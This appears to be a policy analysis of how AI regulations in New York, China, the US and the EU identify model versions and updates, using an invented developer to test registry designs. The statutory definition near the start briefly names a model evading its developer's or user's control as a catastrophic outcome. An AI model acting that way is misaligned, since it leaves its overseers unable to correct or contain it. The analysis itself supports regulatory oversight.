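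Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Using it internally does not count, nor does giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. A developer therefore does not have to file a report when an outside laboratory spends a month testing a model.

| Who publishes | What the report contains |
|---|---|
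| Every frontier developer | The developer's website and a way for people to contact it; the model's release date, languages and types of output; its intended uses; general restrictions or conditions on its use |
| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the developer's safety framework |

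The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

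The required contents don't include a snapshot identifier or the model's name, although a developer is unlikely to omit the name. The release date comes closest to identifying a version. For a modified version, it is unclear whether this means the date the original model was released or the date the modified one was.

A developer can put all of this in a larger document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with a new model. That keeps the burden low, but Abraham and Bucknall found that such documents rarely tie safety results to a snapshot that outsiders can call, and this option does not fix that.

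Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The developer must post the report on its own website, but the provision does not require it to send DIGIT a copy or tell anyone that the report exists. A New York official who wanted a list of the frontier models offered in the state would have to compile it from company websites, and would learn about a new model no earlier than the public. In the EU, by contrast, signatories to the Code of Practice send their Model Reports to the AI Office.

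### Who decides what is "substantially modified"

The Act does not define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk and must describe how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Each large developer therefore sets its own rule for when a modified model requires a report. Wiley observes that New York took the framework requirements from California, so California has the same arrangement.

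There is a decent case for letting developers set this rule themselves. They modify models in many ways, and a fixed legal test could easily measure the wrong thing. A test based on training computation, for instance, would miss a change that lets a model reason for much longer. The developer knows better than a legislature which changes affect the risks it has assessed. It also has to follow the rule it publishes, because a first failure to comply with its own framework can cost it $1 million.

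But that penalty also gives developers a reason to write a vague rule. Suppose one developer promises a new report whenever further training exceeds 5% of the original computation, and another promises one whenever it judges a change to be significant. The Attorney General could check the first promise against records but would find the second very hard to enforce. However, the Act requires the framework to describe these matters "in detail", which gives the state some basis for objecting to the second promise.

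Developers can also change the test that decides whether a retrained model needs a report. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has thirty days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this would let it narrow the test, release a retrained model without a report the next day, and publish the new test four weeks later. It would then have to defend the timing in public, which may be enough to deter a well-known company.

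Smaller frontier developers must produce the basic report but do not have to publish a framework, so they have to interpret the phrase without any text to guide them. A mistake is also less risky for them, because the civil penalties in the Act's section on violations apply only to large developers.

This fits badly with the legislature's aims. In the bill's findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" because not all developers provide consistent information. The Act largely standardizes the report's contents, but not the event that triggers it. Two developers could make the same change to similar models, and only one would have to file a report. DIGIT could presumably fix this by defining the phrase in a regulation. A short list of changes that always count would be enough, and each developer could add others.

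### How later training counts towards the threshold

New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP counts the developer's later training as well as the original run. Unlike the EU's guidelines, New York's definition does not mention computation used to generate training data, so a developer may calculate different totals for the same model in New York and the EU.

Later training can make a small update more significant in law than a large one. Suppose that Alder, the invented developer from the earlier examples, has a model called Wren. Pre-training took 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP and post-training another 0.5 × 10^25, so the first version, at 9.5 × 10^25, is not a frontier model and needs no report. Alder then adds a round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that takes 0.8 × 10^25:

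(9.0 + 0.5 + 0.8) × 10^25 = 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP.

The second version is over the threshold. Since no earlier version of Wren was a frontier model, this one appears to be a *new* frontier model, and Alder owes a report however little the model has changed. If Alder later uses 2.0 × 10^25 operations on a third version, two and a half times as much, it owes a report only if the change is substantial under its own framework.

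The law probably still does not cover the first version after the second crosses the threshold, because New York's definition, unlike the EU's guidelines, does not treat everything from one pre-training run as a single model.

### One quarter of releases

Suppose Alder is privately held, had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and offers its models in both states. In the first quarter of 2027, it releases Heron 5, which took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, then rewrites the chatbot's system prompt, then replaces the January snapshot with a retrained one.

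| Date | Event | What Alder files with DIGIT | What Alder publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 January | The New York law takes effect | Disclosure statement | Frontier AI framework |
| 12 January | Alder releases Heron 5 | Nothing | Transparency report |
| 9 February | Alder rewrites the system prompt | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| 16 March | Alder releases a retrained snapshot | Nothing | Transparency report, if the change is substantial under its framework |

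Alder must also send DIGIT a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use by 30 April. It doesn't have to file anything else with the office unless the portal's form requires more or the information in the disclosure statement changes. If an investor bought six percent of Alder in February, Alder would probably have to report the purchase to DIGIT, but not Heron 5.

Heron 5, the January release, is a new frontier model, and one system card that covers the required contents should satisfy both states.

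The February change is harder to classify. The more natural reading is that Alder has changed how it uses the model and has not modified the model itself, because a model qualifies as a frontier model by the computation used to train it, which a new prompt doesn't change. Someone could argue otherwise, since the Act defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and that system could include the system prompt. Even if the new prompt doesn't create a modified version, Alder's framework could treat such a change as substantial, which would make sense if the January risk assessment relied on refusals that the old prompt helped to produce.

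Suppose instead that the new prompt weakens those refusals, and Alder knows this but leaves the January report on its website unchanged. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Alder's report was accurate when published. The Act does not specifically address whether an accurate report can become misleading when the product changes, so Alder would be wise to add a dated correction.

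Whether the March snapshot needs a report depends on which test Alder chose. Suppose the retraining took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 5% of the original computation, and raised the model's score on a benchmark of cyberattack skills from 41% to 52%. If Alder's framework requires a report when further training exceeds 10% of the original computation, Alder doesn't have to publish one. If the framework requires one when a dangerous-capability score rises by more than the margin of error, Alder must publish a report before or when it releases the snapshot. The second test fits the report's purpose much better, though both sound reasonable.

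Alder could avoid the question by publishing a short report for every retrained snapshot. Each report would take little time to write, but the assessments would take longer. A large developer has to summarise the assessments its framework calls for, and the January results may not hold for the March snapshot.

### Outside checks on the developer's judgement

The state has set up the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. Infobae reports that the center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Those frameworks contain the developers' tests for substantial modification, so the reviews would be a chance to challenge a vague test.

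Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies make public, which leaves out unreleased models. This limit matters less for modified versions, since customers can already use them. If Alder kept both Heron 5 snapshots available, the centre could run the same tests on each and see whether the March one was substantially different. But if Alder withdrew the January snapshot on the day it released the March one, the centre could compare them only if it had already tested the January one.

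Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 with requirements similar to California's and adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers. If those audits cover the developer's rule for modified models, an auditor could ask for every update in the past year and check which ones led to a report. An auditor with access to internal records could find a substantial change that Alder never announced, while a reader of Alder's website or a researcher with an API account could not reliably do so.

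## Filing by service in China and by reporting period in the United States

China records each AI service, such as a chatbot or a phone's built-in assistant, and the entry can stay the same when the company replaces the underlying model. The United States planned to have developers report every quarter on their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order behind the plan in January 2025, and the detailed rule never took effect.

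### Who has to file in China

China's filing rules apply to services that the public can use and that might influence the public, with no computation threshold. A small model can therefore require filing, while an unreleased frontier model does not. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs two overlapping procedures.

The older one, the algorithm filing, has been in force since March 2022. It covers algorithms that recommend, rank, search for or generate content in services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", a phrase the provisions do not define. The translation is from Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. A later regulation on synthetic media extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology to other businesses, according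 to ChinaZ's *网信办发布第四批深度合成服务算法备案信息 小米大语言模型算法等在列*, which reproduces one of the official lists.

The service filing, often called large-model filing, is based on interim measures that took effect in August 2023. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) limits the measures to services that provide generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. It excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A provider of a public chatbot will usually need both filings.

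Neither is a complete record of what Chinese developers release. In October 2026, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, completed a separate registration for publishing model weights and licensing models abroad, according to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. At the time, the commerce ministry was consulting on export controls for 23 AI technologies.

### What the company submits and what it gets back

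For the algorithm filing, the company registers itself in an online system and then adds the algorithm. Within ten working days of starting the service, it must report its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. If the papers are complete, the authority has thirty working days to accept them, issue a filing number and publish the entry. The company must then show the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information.

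The service filing takes more work, and the company has to complete it before launch. The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes the steps. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the regulator, assesses its own service, and submits:

- information about the service's functions, algorithm, training data and content review;
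- a safety assessment report, the service agreement and the privacy policy;
- the rules its data labellers followed, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions;
- details of the API, and test accounts both with and without the additional moderation.

The paired accounts let officials see how much of the service's behaviour comes from the model and how much from the filters around it. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the service. If the service fails, the company has to revise the papers or adjust the model before trying again. If it passes, the national regulator does its own review and issues a filing number.

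"Filing" is therefore a misleading name for a procedure that works much like an approval. Neither the EU's notification nor New York's disclosure statement requires the authority to test anything first. The Chinese regulator learns far more about the service at filing, but has much more work to repeat if the service changes.

### The lighter registration for services built on a filed model

A company that only calls someone else's filed model, through an API or otherwise, can use a shorter procedure known in China as registration. The local office handles registration, which requires no safety assessment report and gives the company a "launch number" instead of a filing number.

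Which of the two routes applies depends on what the company does to the model. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a 2026 article for companies, explains that writing prompts, arranging workflows or connecting a document store normally leaves the company on the lighter route. A company that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public under its own name generally needs the full filing. A company that substantially retrains a filed model and controls the result may also need it. The public rules do not set a figure for how much fine-tuning requires the full filing, whereas the EU has a one-third test that a company can calculate. Mondaq suggests looking at whether the weights changed, whether the capabilities changed materially, and who controls the model and answers for its output.

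Apps already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or launch number, prominently or on the product's details page. This requirement resembles the customer checks that McKernon and colleagues proposed and shows that such a scheme can operate at scale, although the number identifies only the service, not the model version.

Fines for neglecting the algorithm filing are small (10,000 to 100,000 yuan) and apply only in serious cases or if the company refuses to correct the problem. Losing market access is a bigger threat than the fines. A national campaign that began in April 2026 made missing filings and registrations an early priority. In its first phase, regulators took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, although that figure covers all kinds of violations.

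### Whether a new version needs a new filing

Under the rules, a new model version does not in itself require a new filing or an update. The algorithm provisions, which do not mention versions, require a company to update its entry within ten working days when the "filed information" changes, and to cancel it within twenty working days of ending the service. The 2023 measures refer back to those provisions for changes and cancellations, so the ten-day limit strictly applies only to the algorithm filing. The deadline for the much larger set of papers behind a service filing is less clear.

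Whether a company must amend its filing when it updates a model depends on what counts as filed information. The provisions list the self-assessment report among the items a company files. On a broad reading, any update that makes the self-assessment inaccurate would require an amendment within ten working days. On a narrow reading, the duty covers only details such as the company's name, the product and its purpose, and a company could replace the model many times without amending the filing.

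Official figures suggest that practice is closer to the narrow reading. In September and October 2026, 133 new generative AI services completed the filing and only one existing filing changed, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). More than 1,100 services were already on file when the period began. Many of their providers must have updated a model in those two months, so most updates evidently did not lead to an announced change. Providers may still have reported some updates to the regulator privately, since the notice may count only changes to the published details.

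A company can therefore be fairly confident that a new snapshot doesn't automatically require a new filing. A large change in capabilities may still require some action, so it is sensible to ask the provincial office before launch.

### How precisely the entries name a model

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications or functions had completed the lighter registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Filings grew by two-thirds in ten months while registrations more than doubled, as expected if more companies are building on models that others have already filed. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the totals are not counts of models or companies.

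The published entries identify products clearly but barely identify versions. The February 2024 algorithm list gives each algorithm's name, the company and its role, the product, the main use and the filing number, but has no column for the version. The way it divides products into entries also has little to do with models. The scanning app CamScanner has three entries, for improving images, answering questions about documents and recognising text, while the phone maker vivo has one entry for a language model that serves two apps.

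In July 2026, China's internet regulator announced seven generative AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI and Xiaomi's assistant. Apple's entry names the service, the filing company (Apple's technology subsidiary in Shanghai), the device and the completion date of 8 July, according to UDN's *陸版蘋果AI上線 快了*. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reports that Xiaomi received another entry in September, for miclaw. A company therefore files again for a new service, even on the same phones.

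The filing numbers suggest how long an entry can last. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) lists three that now appear in official records for several iPhone models. The one for Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, known abroad as Qwen, ends in 20230901, apparently a date in September 2023. Alibaba has released several generations of Qwen models since then. Later changes to the file may not show in the number, but someone who reads it on an iPhone in 2026 cannot tell from it which generation is in use.

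Apple's filing number contains the digits 20250616. If they give the date the application entered the system, the filing took almost thirteen months. Apple is unusual because it is a foreign company that had to find Chinese partners for its models, and most filings may be much quicker. Still, a review that can take close to that long could not be repeated for each model snapshot.

### Quarterly reports in the United States

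The American plan began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the government to demand information from industry. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models, or intending to, had to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

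The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis" without fixing a schedule. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a quarterly one. A company would notify the bureau each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months, as would owners of very large computing clusters. The bureau would then send questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have thirty days to answer.

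The bureau expected between zero and fifteen companies to pass the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. If fifteen companies reported, that would be

5,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 333 hours per company a year, or about 83 hours per quarter.

This is roughly two weeks' work for one person each quarter, which is modest for companies that spend billions on training. The estimate covers reporting but not the red-team tests.

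President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized its proposal. The California and New York laws also use the 10^26 threshold.

### An update between filings

The two designs fail in different places when a developer changes a model after its first filing. Suppose that Alder had offered its Heron 3 chatbot to the public in China and had also been subject to the American proposal. Its changes over the year would probably have had these results:

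| Change | Chinese filings | Proposed quarterly reports |
|---|---|---|
| March: new system prompt and retrained classifier | A change of details if the broad reading applies, otherwise nothing | Nothing, because there is no large training run |
| May: retrained snapshot, using 10^25 FLOP | A change of details if the broad reading applies; a new filing is possible but unlikely | Nothing, if the bureau counts the retraining alone |
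| July: lower precision, and routing to Heron 3 Mini | Unclear, since a different model now answers within the same service | Nothing, because Mini's own run is far below the threshold |
| November: retrained snapshot sold as Heron 4 | At least a change of details, because the public name is different | Nothing, unless the retraining exceeds 10^26 FLOP |

Despite its poor showing in the quarterly column, the US proposal would have provided notice before training, which the Chinese system doesn't attempt. Alder would have had to report the original pre-training run up to six months before starting it. In China, the regulator might first hear of the model when Alder prepared to launch the service. The bureau could also have learned of later changes if it had thought to ask for, say, recent red-team results.

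Reporting by period also makes the delay depend on when in the period an event occurs. Under the proposed schedule, reports for the second quarter were due on 15 July, so an event on 1 April could go unreported for 105 days, and an identical one on 30 June for only 15. China's limit of ten working days runs from the change itself, so the same limit applies whatever the date, provided that the company recognises that it has to report the change.

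The bureau could have covered updates by requiring each quarterly report to include a dated list of every snapshot released in the period. This would have been little extra work for a company that already keeps such a list. But the bureau wanted to learn who was training what, so its proposal covered training runs and mostly left out the products built from them.

### Federal proposals since the revocation

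In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bring back a federal duty in a stronger form. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying them, and provide information about them on request. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

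## Describing a version precisely enough to identify it

Most filings that governments require today could not be used to tell two versions of a model apart. A register meant to distinguish versions can describe each one by its product name, a dated snapshot identifier, a cryptographic hash of its weights, or a full list of the deployed configuration. Each of these descriptions is more specific than the one before it, but also changes more often. The table applies all four to Heron, a chatbot that the fictional developer Alder changed repeatedly over twelve months.

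| Description | What it distinguishes | What it misses | Different values in Alder's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | Products that the developer markets separately | Retrained versions sold under the same name | 2 |
| Dated snapshot identifier | Versions that customers can call separately | Changes to prompts, classifiers and routing, and sometimes to precision | 4, including Heron 3 Mini |
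| Hash of the weights | Any two sets of weight files | Everything outside the files | 5, because July's low-precision copy has its own hash |
| Deployed configuration | Combinations of weights, prompt, classifiers, routing, tools and limits | Settings that each customer chooses | At least 6 |

Product names are mainly useful for finding an entry. A customer who has heard of Heron 3 can look it up, but the name alone doesn't distinguish the January snapshot from the one that replaced it in May.

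A dated snapshot identifier is precise enough to identify a version, if the developer issues one. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra has no date in its identifier, so a filing for it would have to give the release date separately.

One snapshot can also have several identifiers. The same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is called claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 on Anthropic's own API and anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0 on Amazon Bedrock. An entry should list all of these names, along with any aliases and the dates when each alias started and stopped pointing to the snapshot. Release dates are a poor substitute for alias dates because, according to a 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot. A customer who called an alias during that week could have reached either version.

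### What a hash adds

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one bit gives a different one. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, has a model-signing format that uses these hashes. The developer lists the hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and digitally signs the whole list. Anyone who has the files can check that they match the signed list.

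Hashes reveal some changes that identifiers do not. When Alder lowers the numerical precision of heron-3-0520 in July, it creates a new set of weight files, which changes the hash but not the identifier. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on models compressed in this way, describes a draft standard that would record separate hashes for the original weights, the compressed copy and the compression tool.

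However, a hash doesn't show how different two versions are. It changes completely whether Alder retrains the model for months or merely converts the files to another format. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that hashes stop matching after any change to the weights, so they can't show that one model descends from another. A register needs a separate field to record descent.

If a developer keeps its weights private, outsiders cannot check them against the filed hash. The hash is still worth filing, because Alder could not later pass off different weights to investigators as the registered ones. But the hash doesn't establish which weights produced a particular customer's answer. Sharif, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that signatures on stored model files do not cover the model's answers, and that no production system signs each answer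 in a way that ties it to a version.

### How much the configuration can change a result

On 3 September 2026, the organisation ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all the games.

The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that runs a model through a test and controls what information it receives and retains. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model itself saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

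The two headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% came from the "max" level and the 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize tested six levels in each harness, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
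| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Scores are 36 points higher with the Provider Adapter harness than with the Standard harness at "max" effort, and 45 points higher at "high". Effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter harness. The better results also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run and about $26,000 for the 62.7% run. A register entry that identified the model only as gpt-6-astra would be consistent with every score in the table.

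OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old context raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Both are ordinary settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its main point.

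Leaving out the harness has already misled readers. Widely repeated stories compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and that the outlet's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a big improvement but a much smaller one than the stories implied.

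ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games, and the same settings might have a smaller or larger effect in a test of dangerous capabilities. They very likely matter in at least some such tests, since a long cyberattack also requires a model to remember what it has tried.

 

A regulator who relies on an evaluation therefore needs to know how the developer ran it, including the model's memory, tools and reasoning effort. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts that companies may test with different general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". That would be a sensible rule for a register too. Customers choose many of these settings themselves, so an entry can't list every combination in use, but it can give the limits and the most capable settings on offer.

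### The identifying fields in the EU's form

The EU has come closest to a standard description of a model. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* accompanies the transparency chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must document the information in it but may use another format. Besides the provider's legal name, these fields help to identify a model:

| Field | What the provider enters | Who can receive it |
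|---|---|---|
| Model name | A unique identifier, such as "Llama 3.1-405B"; the identifier of the collection, if there is one; the names of the public versions that the document covers | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| Model authenticity | Evidence of provenance and authenticity, "where available", such as a secure hash for distributed files or the URL endpoint for a service | AI Office, national authorities |
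| Release date | The date of first release through any channel | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| Union market release date | The date on which the provider placed the model on the EU market | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| Model dependencies | Any model already on the market that this one modifies, with the version if there are several | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |

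Downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model, should get their information without having to ask, whereas the authorities receive theirs only on request and only where strictly necessary for their work. The form is therefore a record that the model provider keeps, and completing it does not create a register entry.

The name field loosely covers the first two rungs of the ladder. "Llama 3.1-405B" specifies a generation and a size, but not a dated snapshot. A provider must list the names of its public versions, but a name could be an alias, so Alder could list heron-3 without stating which snapshot the name refers to.

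The authenticity field reaches the third rung only for models whose files the provider distributes. For a service, the suggested evidence is a web address, which does not identify the model running behind it. For instance, OpenAI offers both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra through its Responses API, so the endpoint alone would not distinguish them. Oddly, downstream providers don't receive this field, although a company that has downloaded a model could easily compare its hash with the official one.

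The form gives one release date for the model and none for the versions it lists. The Commission treats everything from one pre-training run as the same model, so Alder's form would presumably still give the January date after the May and November releases. But the form also has its own date and version number. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories update the documentation for new versions of the same model and keep the old editions until ten years after the model's market release. An official could compare editions to work out roughly when Alder added heron-3-0520.

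The dependencies field is useful when Birch, the other invented company, fine-tunes Heron 3, because Birch has to name the model and the relevant version. It is less useful for Alder's own updates, because if the May snapshot is still the same model, Alder can apparently enter "N/A" and leave the relationship between its snapshots unrecorded. The wording refers to "modification or fine-tuning", so it is also unclear whether a developer that trains a model on another model's answers has to name that other model.

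The form has no fields for the system prompt, safety classifiers or routing. Upper-tier providers supply the system prompt in their Model Reports, but the AI Office would have to combine the two documents to reconstruct even part of a deployed configuration.

Some large developers have not committed to this documentation. The signatories listed on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or DeepSeek. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's documentation duties.

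### What developers publish about their versions

Developers already publish much of the information that a register would need, but they rarely connect it. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement dates and safety evaluations. They also scored seven hosts, which run models for customers, on four further questions.

| What the developer does | Developers |
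|---|---|
| Exposes dated or otherwise versioned identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can use to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a central list of the snapshots its aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the snapshot it evaluated, in a form that customers can call | 1 of 9 |
| States which dated snapshot its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 that offer both a chatbot and an API |
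| Lets an outsider tie an API response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 of 9 |

The single developer in the fourth row, Anthropic, only partly meets the criterion. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified the single rater's scores but did not produce a second set, so nobody knows how closely two independent raters would agree. The zeros are probably more reliable than the totals, because the researchers searched for counterexamples wherever every developer had scored zero.

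GPT-5 shows that a well-documented model can still be hard to identify. Its forty-page system card gives safety scores by category, but the labels in the card don't match the snapshot that customers use. An auditor who gets a harmful answer from the August 2025 snapshot therefore can't tell which label's scores apply, or whether OpenAI tested that snapshot or another build. The auditor also can't learn from OpenAI's usage policies which rules applied to the system it tested, because those policies cover the whole service.

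A short table in the system card matching each label to a snapshot would solve the naming problem. But it would not prove that the snapshot in service is the one OpenAI tested, because the identifier in an API response is the developer's own claim.

Some hosts in the study show that more precise records are feasible. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who notes the hash can later confirm that the files are identical. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

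A version is also harder to describe fully when other companies host it. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can behave differently on each. A developer can list its hosts in a register entry but may not be able to describe their configurations.

### A sample entry

In October, an entry for Alder's May snapshot could look like this, with a public column and a confidential column that only the authority can read.

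| Field | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | ALDER-0007, never reused | None |
| Developer | Alder | Contact for urgent incidents |
| Product name | Heron 3 | None |
| Snapshot identifier | heron-3-0520; alder.heron-3-0520 at one cloud host | Internal build number |
| Alias | heron-3, since 20 May | None |
| Availability | Released 20 May; not withdrawn | Planned withdrawal date |
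| Parent | January pre-training run; previous snapshot heron-3-0115 | Internal name of the run |
| Training computation | Above 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, including 10^25 for the May update |
| Hashes of the weights | Confirmation that the authority holds them | One for the original files and one for the low-precision copy |
| Configuration log | 1 July: lower precision, and routing to heron-3-mini-0701. 8 September: longer reasoning | System prompts, classifier versions and thresholds, routing rules, exact reasoning limits |
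| Safety evaluation | Title and date of the report; snapshot tested; safeguards on or off; reasoning effort, tools and memory | Detailed results without safeguards; test questions |

Suppose someone reports that the chatbot wrote working attack code on 12 October. Investigators can see from the entry that the answer came from either heron-3-0520 at low precision or heron-3-mini-0701, and that the longer reasoning limit was in force. They can then ask Alder for the log of that one conversation to find out which snapshot answered. They can also check whether the safety evaluation allowed for the longer reasoning. If Alder ran its tests in May with the old limit, the results are weak evidence of what the chatbot could do in October.

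The reasons for confidentiality differ by field. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from a hash, but a published hash would let someone selling stolen weights prove that the weights are genuine. This concern doesn't apply to a model whose weights are already public, and publishing its hash helps users check their copies.

The entry gives the public a range for the training computation and the authority an exact figure. The Commission's form also varies the level of detail by recipient. The AI Office can get the computation to two significant figures, and national authorities can get only the order of magnitude. The AI Office can also get the number of parameters, while national authorities and downstream providers get a range for that number.

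### How much detail is worth having

Without the configuration log, the investigators in October would have to rely on the company they were investigating to reconstruct its own history. Detail also helps before an incident, because an official can see when an evaluation no longer matches the product.

The main objections concern trade secrets and security. Routing rules and exact computation figures could help competitors estimate a developer's costs, and classifier thresholds could help attackers get around the safeguards. Marking these fields confidential does not remove the risk, because an authority that held the full configurations of every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies and criminals. The AI Act requires recipients of the EU's documentation to protect it with adequate cybersecurity, but the information would be safer if the authority never received it.

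The authority could therefore leave the details with the developer and collect only a hash of them. Each time Alder changed the chatbot, it would save the prompt, classifier versions and routing rules in a file and send the authority the file's hash. If investigators later demanded the file, they could recompute the hash to confirm that Alder had not rewritten the record after the incident. This seems worthwhile for tracing incidents, even though investigators would have to trust that the record was accurate when Alder made it, and the authority could not use the hash to spot problems in the meantime.

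Detailed entries also become outdated. A snapshot's identifier, release date and parent never change, so Alder can file them once. But the configuration changed in July and again in September, and a real developer might change a prompt every week or test several variants on different groups of users at once. An entry for the current configuration could then be wrong on the day the developer files it, and might mislead investigators more than a blank field would. A dated log avoids part of this problem because an old line remains true of its period. The register should add new lines without overwriting old ones.

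Some fields should be public even if the authority receives all of them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that commitments and laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which cannot by itself create the trust and accountability that public information does. The case for keeping snapshot identifiers, aliases and release dates secret is weak, since customers need them to use the model.

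The parent field would probably cause more argument. Alder may not want customers to know that Heron 4 comes from the same pre-training run as Heron 3, because the new number makes the advance look bigger. That commercial reason for secrecy is not a strong one, because customers and researchers who know that two models share a base have good reason to check whether a weakness in one also appears in the other.

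## Deciding which updates need a new entry or notice

No single trigger covers every important update, so a register will probably need both a simple trigger that requires the developer to log each change and a more demanding one that requires it to retest the model after a large change. The main candidate triggers are added training computation, a capability gain on fixed tests, a shift in behaviour, a change to a named component, and elapsed time.

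### Five possible triggers

Added training computation is the easiest trigger to measure, because developers already count it for other filings. A rule could require a new entry when training since the last filing exceeds, say, 10% of the original computation. The count has to run from the last filing rather than the last update, since a developer could otherwise train in three rounds of 4% each and never file. The EU uses a similar trigger of one third for companies that modify someone else's model.

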